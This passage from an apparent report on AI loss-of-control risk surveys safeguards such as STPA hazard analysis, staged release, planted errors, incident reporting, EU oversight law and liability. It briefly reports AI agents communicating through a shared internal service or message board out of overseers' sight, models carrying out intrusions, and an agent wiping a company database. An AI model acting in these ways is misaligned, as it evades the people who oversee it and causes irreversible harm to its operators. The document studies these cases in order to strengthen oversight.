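Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely gradual disempowerment is. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal judgement is that there is a 50% chance humanity will gradually hand over control to advanced AI and die out as a result. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates governments that respond to dramatic crises, neglect slower problems and gradually lose the expertise to overrule AI. The simulated governments pass the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some safeguards. Sahoo chose the equations that produce these numbers and didn't fit them to any real government.

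Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, workers' share of national income, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. Most of these would show how much people use AI or how much they earn, but not whether they have lost influence. Workers' share of income can also fall for other reasons, such as companies moving factories abroad.

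The definition by Chin and colleagues suggests a more direct test, which is to see whether people still get what they set out to get when powerful institutions would prefer something else:

| | Evidence for the hypothesis | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | AI replaces workers, and neither ownership nor public payments make up for their lost pay | Workers' pay falls, but most people keep a similar share of total income in other ways |
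| Government | Policy follows public opinion less closely where AI has replaced more workers and officials | Voters keep winning policies that AI companies spend heavily to defeat |
| Reversal | Governments and companies repeatedly try to take work back from AI and fail | People take the work back, even at some cost |

Governments can currently overrule AI companies. The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline is evidence that the American state was still in control, but it doesn't show that ordinary Americans were, since they had no vote on it.

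The most useful study would compare similar places that adopt AI at different speeds. Researchers could record how often public policy matches what voters want in each place, then check whether the match gets worse first where AI has replaced the most taxpayers and officials. If policy there still matched what voters wanted ten years later, the hypothesis would look much weaker. If it didn't, people in the slower places would have a warning while their governments and employers still needed them.

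## Which measures reduce the risk, and how well do they work?

People can act on each of the four links between a technical fault and a loss of control. They can look for unintended behaviour before a system goes into use, help supervisors notice errors, and keep staff able to do the work themselves. Interpretability research aims to make systems less opaque, but it can't yet explain most of what a large model does, so most practical measures don't rely on it. Incident reporting and law affect all four links, because reporting gives companies information and law gives them a reason to be careful.

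### Looking for hazards before release

Nancy Leveson's method for finding the states that a system must never enter is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It has four steps, which we can try on the ambulance program that Arnold and Toner imagined:

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The loss is a patient who dies before reaching treatment. A hazard is a state that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough, such as a queue of ambulances outside a full hospital. Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint: the program must not send patients to a hospital that can't take them.
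2. **Draw the control structure.** The program directs the ambulances, dispatchers can override the program, and hospitals report how many beds are free.
3. **List the unsafe control actions.** Engineers ask how each action, or its absence, could cause a hazard.
4. **Write the loss scenarios.** Engineers work out why someone might take each unsafe action.

For the dispatchers' power to override the program, the third step might produce this list:

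| What could go wrong with the override | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | Dispatchers leave the program alone while ambulances queue in Queens |
| It does harm | Dispatchers reject a good decision and send a heart patient to a hospital with no heart specialist |
| It comes at the wrong time | Dispatchers step in after ten ambulances have joined the queue |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | Dispatchers give control back before anyone has fixed the fault |

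The dispatchers might fail to step in because their screens show predicted beds but not waiting ambulances. Engineers could add the queue to the screens and also stop the program from choosing any hospital with more than three ambulances outside. Neither change requires anyone to know why the network preferred Queens.

The method also covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI system can create a hazard while operating exactly as its developers trained it. Dobbe gives the example of a Tesla on Autopilot that failed to brake for a lorry crossing its path in Florida in 2016, killing the driver. Tesla's first statement emphasised that drivers must stay engaged, but investigators found that the system couldn't recognise a crossing lorry and that its design let drivers disengage for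 long periods. Dobbe's proposed constraint is that either the car must detect such predictable obstacles or Tesla must limit the system to places where missing them can't cause a crash.

Some researchers now apply STPA to the most capable models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards must always match what a model can do. If a model becomes too capable for its safeguards, the developer must improve them or restrict the model. OpenAI broke a constraint of this kind before the Hugging Face attack, when it tested capable agents without the monitoring software it already had.

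The best evidence that STPA prevents accidents in software comes from a pilot study at Google. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a Google service. Google judged that finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for little work, but it is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, and the study concerned the reliability of an ordinary online service. The method can also miss hazards that engineers leave out of their diagram. A team that didn't think of OpenAI's shared internal service as a way for agents to talk to one another would have missed that hazard.

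### Releasing a system in stages

Releasing a new system to a few users first can limit the damage from hazards the developer has missed. CrowdStrike sent its faulty update to all its customers at once, and 8.5 million devices crashed. If it had started with 1% of its customers and waited an hour, about 85,000 devices would have crashed. The company later promised to stagger its updates.

Staged release works well for faults that are common and obvious. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 uses, a first stage of 10,000 uses has only a 9.5% chance of triggering it (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), while a stage of a million uses will almost certainly trigger it. But someone also has to recognise the fault before the next stage begins, which is unlikely if it takes years to cause trouble.

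### Pauses that give people time

After the Flash Crash, American regulators tightened the rules for halting the stock market. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% it stops for the day. A halt gives investors time to find out why prices are falling and decide whether to buy, but it doesn't correct anything by itself.

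These halts took effect four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The market reopened each time without a repeat of the Flash Crash, though nobody can know what would have happened without the halts. They probably work best when the trouble is confusion or a faulty program, because a 15-minute pause can't fix a real problem such as a pandemic.

A badly designed trading halt can make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators then suspended the rule. Many observers thought that traders had rushed to sell before the next halt trapped them. In the United States on 24 August 2015, separate limits on individual securities produced nearly 1,300 halts, and traders then struggled to price funds that held the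 halted shares.

Engineers can build delays into AI agents. One agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds, and it would have done much less harm if the software had kept deleted data for a week. A delay is often better than asking a person to approve every deletion, because someone who gets 200 requests a day may stop reading them. Delays are less useful when waiting is dangerous, as it is for a patient in an ambulance.

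### Planted errors

Supervisors tend to miss errors that rarely occur. Airports deal with this problem in security screening by using software that adds an image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then immediately displays a message saying it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people detect real ones. Students looked for rare letters hidden among similar shapes, with and without extra planted letters that came with feedback. In an experiment with 32 students, the planted letters raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, or about a quarter fewer misses, without significantly increasing false alarms.

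In another experiment, students looked for both T and O. When every planted letter was a T, they got better at finding real Ts but not real Os. This is a serious limit for AI, because the errors people most need to catch may be ones nobody has thought to plant. The "rare" letters were also fairly common, appearing in a fifth of the ordinary displays in the experiment with 32 students, so a supervisor who meets one real error in 2,000 cases has a much harder job than those students did.

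Planted errors also have to be convincing. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some of the fake threat images shown to airport baggage screeners look unrealistic, which could make them less effective.

Planting errors is a way to measure how alert supervisors are, even if it doesn't make them more alert. An error that everyone misses leaves no record, so a manager usually can't tell whether her staff are catching 30% of errors or 90%. If she plants 200 errors and they catch 60, their rate for errors of that kind is probably between 24% and 36%.

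*EduPanel* (2026) measured how well experts catch an AI system's errors. The experts checked the system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Larger errors were easier to catch, but the experts still missed 45% of those that were four points off. They also didn't always act on what they noticed. They revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, and 17% after seeing a correct AI rating.

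*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes running tests like these at work by secretly adding mistakes to the help people get from AI. A hospital that did this would need a reliable way to withdraw each mistake before it affected a patient.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Prisons in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials see its rating and then confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Officials might think more independently if they had to record their own view before seeing the program's rating.

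*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with 150 people in Spain. Participants read witness statements about three crimes and rated the likelihood that each defendant was guilty as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system gave good advice on the first two cases and bad advice on the last.

| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
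|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| When confirming or changing the AI's answer | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who judged first did much better until they saw the AI's bad advice. Many changed their minds after seeing it, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. Of the 150, 25 accepted the AI's wrong answer and 67 chose "medium", so the advice made more people unsure than it persuaded. A system that kept the original judgement and sent any disagreement to a second person would preserve more of the benefit.

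Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer can also waste good advice. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2% of people who saw its answer first judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of people who had not yet seen it.

Doctors in an American trial gained little from giving their own opinion before seeing the AI's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors difficult written cases and a specially adapted version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without AI, doctors scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who gave their own first. The model alone did about as well as the doctors who used it, so it gave little bad advice that forming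 their own opinion first could have protected them from.

The trial also found that doctors could influence the model's answers. In a sample of cases, all three of a doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time if it had been given the doctor's answer, but 3% of the time if it hadn't. This happened even though the researchers had instructed the model to analyse each case independently first. Withholding the doctor's answer until the model has finished would be safer.

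Results elsewhere are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), making people commit to a judgement reduces automation bias more reliably than showing them explanations, at least in simple one-off decisions. But three methods of making people think harder failed in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people often found the most effective methods frustrating. A busy doctor who has to enter a judgement before seeing the AI's answer may type anything to get past that step.

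These methods are therefore most useful where the AI is often wrong and the person has relevant knowledge, and less useful where the AI is usually better than the person checking it.

### Practising without the system

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that automation leaves people least prepared for the cases where their supervision matters most, such as rare events that need deep skill. Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration urged them to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions.

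Practice seems to help pilots keep their manual flying skills. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann published a simulator study of 126 airline pilots. Those on short-haul routes, who land much more often, flew a manual approach more precisely than those on long-haul routes. The pilots hadn't been assigned to their routes at random, so other differences between them may have contributed.

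Pilots need to practise more than flying by hand. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to control the plane had held up fairly well, even though many seldom practised, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. An hour of manual flying in good weather exercises few of these skills, so airlines also need simulator sessions in which something unexpected goes wrong.

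There seem to be no published trials of regular drills for people who use AI. The Polish colonoscopy study gives a reason to doubt that drills would help. Its doctors still got practice from doing many examinations without AI, but they found fewer adenomas in those examinations than before they began using AI. If this was because they made less effort, more practice might not help unless someone also measured their results and told them.

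Drills in which doctors examine real patients without AI can also cause harm. In one colonoscopy trial, software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 14.4 percentage points. If doctors switched the software off for one patient in 20, they would miss adenomas in about 7 more patients per 1,000 (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.144). They could avoid this by practising on recorded examinations.

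An organisation should test whether its fallback works. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program shuts down some of the company's servers during working hours, so that engineers discover weaknesses when they are available to respond. An insurer that relies on AI could have its staff decide a small sample of claims by hand every month. It would soon learn whether staff know which forms to use, and it could estimate how many days it would take to switch entirely to manual processing.

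### Reporting incidents and near misses

On 1 December 1974, the crew of an airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but had no established way to warn those at other airlines.

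The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names and warns the industry about dangers. The Federal Aviation Administration usually waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, though not for accidents or crimes. People therefore have a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed.

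Aviation became much safer in the following decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so it is hard to say how much the reports contributed. The reports also can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report.

AI has no equally established system for reporting incidents. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to regulators, and that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects reports of AI incidents from around the world. California passed a law in 2025 that requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. These arrangements mainly cover serious harm or cases that are already public. Htin proposes that organisations using AI should also have to report major failures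 and near misses to a central database.

One company's disclosure has already helped another find problems. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to discover intrusions by its own models. OpenAI staff had seen agents using a message board in May, so a confidential reporting system might have brought such cases to light sooner.

Lessons from incident reports may not last as long in AI as in aviation. Airlines fly the same model of aircraft for decades, but developers replace AI models within months, and a new model may have different faults. Reports of mistakes in how companies use AI, such as leaving a test machine connected to the internet, should stay useful for longer.

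### The legal duty to have human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, reject its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

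The duty was due to apply to most of these systems from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. There is therefore no record yet of whether Article 14 reduces harm.

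Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that rules requiring human oversight work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people can't reliably do the oversight the policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because officials can answer any criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision.

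The supervisor may then take the blame for a system she had little chance of correcting. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Htin calls a person in this position a "liability sponge".

A defender of Article 14 could reply that it requires companies to make effective oversight possible, not merely to assign a supervisor, so an interface that hides the evidence a supervisor needs would not comply. Removing human checks also wouldn't improve a bad algorithm, and the checks sometimes work, as they did when American officials called off the operation against the Chinese ship.

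Green wants government agencies, before they use an algorithm, to show that it suits the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. He then wants the public to be able to review the agency's justification. He doesn't propose simply removing the person. Htin would also keep a human role, but would treat an organisation as negligent if it gave someone that role without designing the system around what people can do.

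Green's criticism is strong when the supervisor's job is to catch rare errors. Warning supervisors about automation bias won't help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent it. Green's criticism is weaker for cases like the Swedish breast-screening trial, where radiologists had substantial work of their own and the overall results were good. To help distinguish the two kinds of oversight, regulators could require a company that claims its oversight is effective to plant serious errors and report what share its supervisors catch.

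### Liability for harm that nobody foresaw

Courts can also make companies pay for harm after it happens. Under American negligence law, a victim usually has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Judges sometimes explain this with a formula:

B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, a company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the expected loss without it, which is the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If a $50,000 safeguard would prevent a 1% chance of a $10 million loss, the expected loss is $100,000, so a company that leaves out the safeguard is negligent.

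The victim also has to show that the harm was foreseeable, which is difficult when even the developer can't explain what the system did. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines an AI agent that controls a home's appliances and turns on the stove while the resident is asleep, leaving her badly burned. Her lawyer would argue that anyone could foresee a fire if software controls a stove, while the developer's lawyer would argue that nobody could have predicted the particular chain of events that made the agent turn it on. The result may depend on how broadly the court describes the harm.

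Abungu wants courts to use broad categories when they decide whether a developer owed the victim a duty of care, treating it as foreseeable that autonomous agents can injure people through malfunction, misalignment or misuse. Courts would still examine the details when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether its carelessness was closely enough connected to the injury. Gabriel Weil makes a similar proposal for judging that connection, and Maarten Herbosch argues more generally that negligence law needs adjustment but not replacement. Other scholars think it is unclear what courts will do.

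Abungu argues that developers choose to build opaque systems because they perform well, so they shouldn't be allowed to use that opacity as a defence. This is only partly convincing, because nobody yet knows how to build an equally capable language model that people can fully understand. But a developer can still choose whether to let an opaque model control a stove, and whether to add a simple device that cuts its power when nobody is in the kitchen.

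Htin points out that once a type of failure has appeared often enough in a public database of incident reports, a developer can't easily defend itself by claiming that the failure was unforeseeable.

Victims may find it easier to get compensation in the EU. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link, provided the victim shows that it is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

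Liability can affect decisions before an accident. If the law made the insurer pay for all the damage its system might do, instead of half, the insurer would stop using the system when the expected harm was half as large. But this only works if the company can afford to pay and victims can identify what harmed them. A patient whose doctor overlooks a growth is unlikely to find out that the doctor had become less careful after years of using AI.
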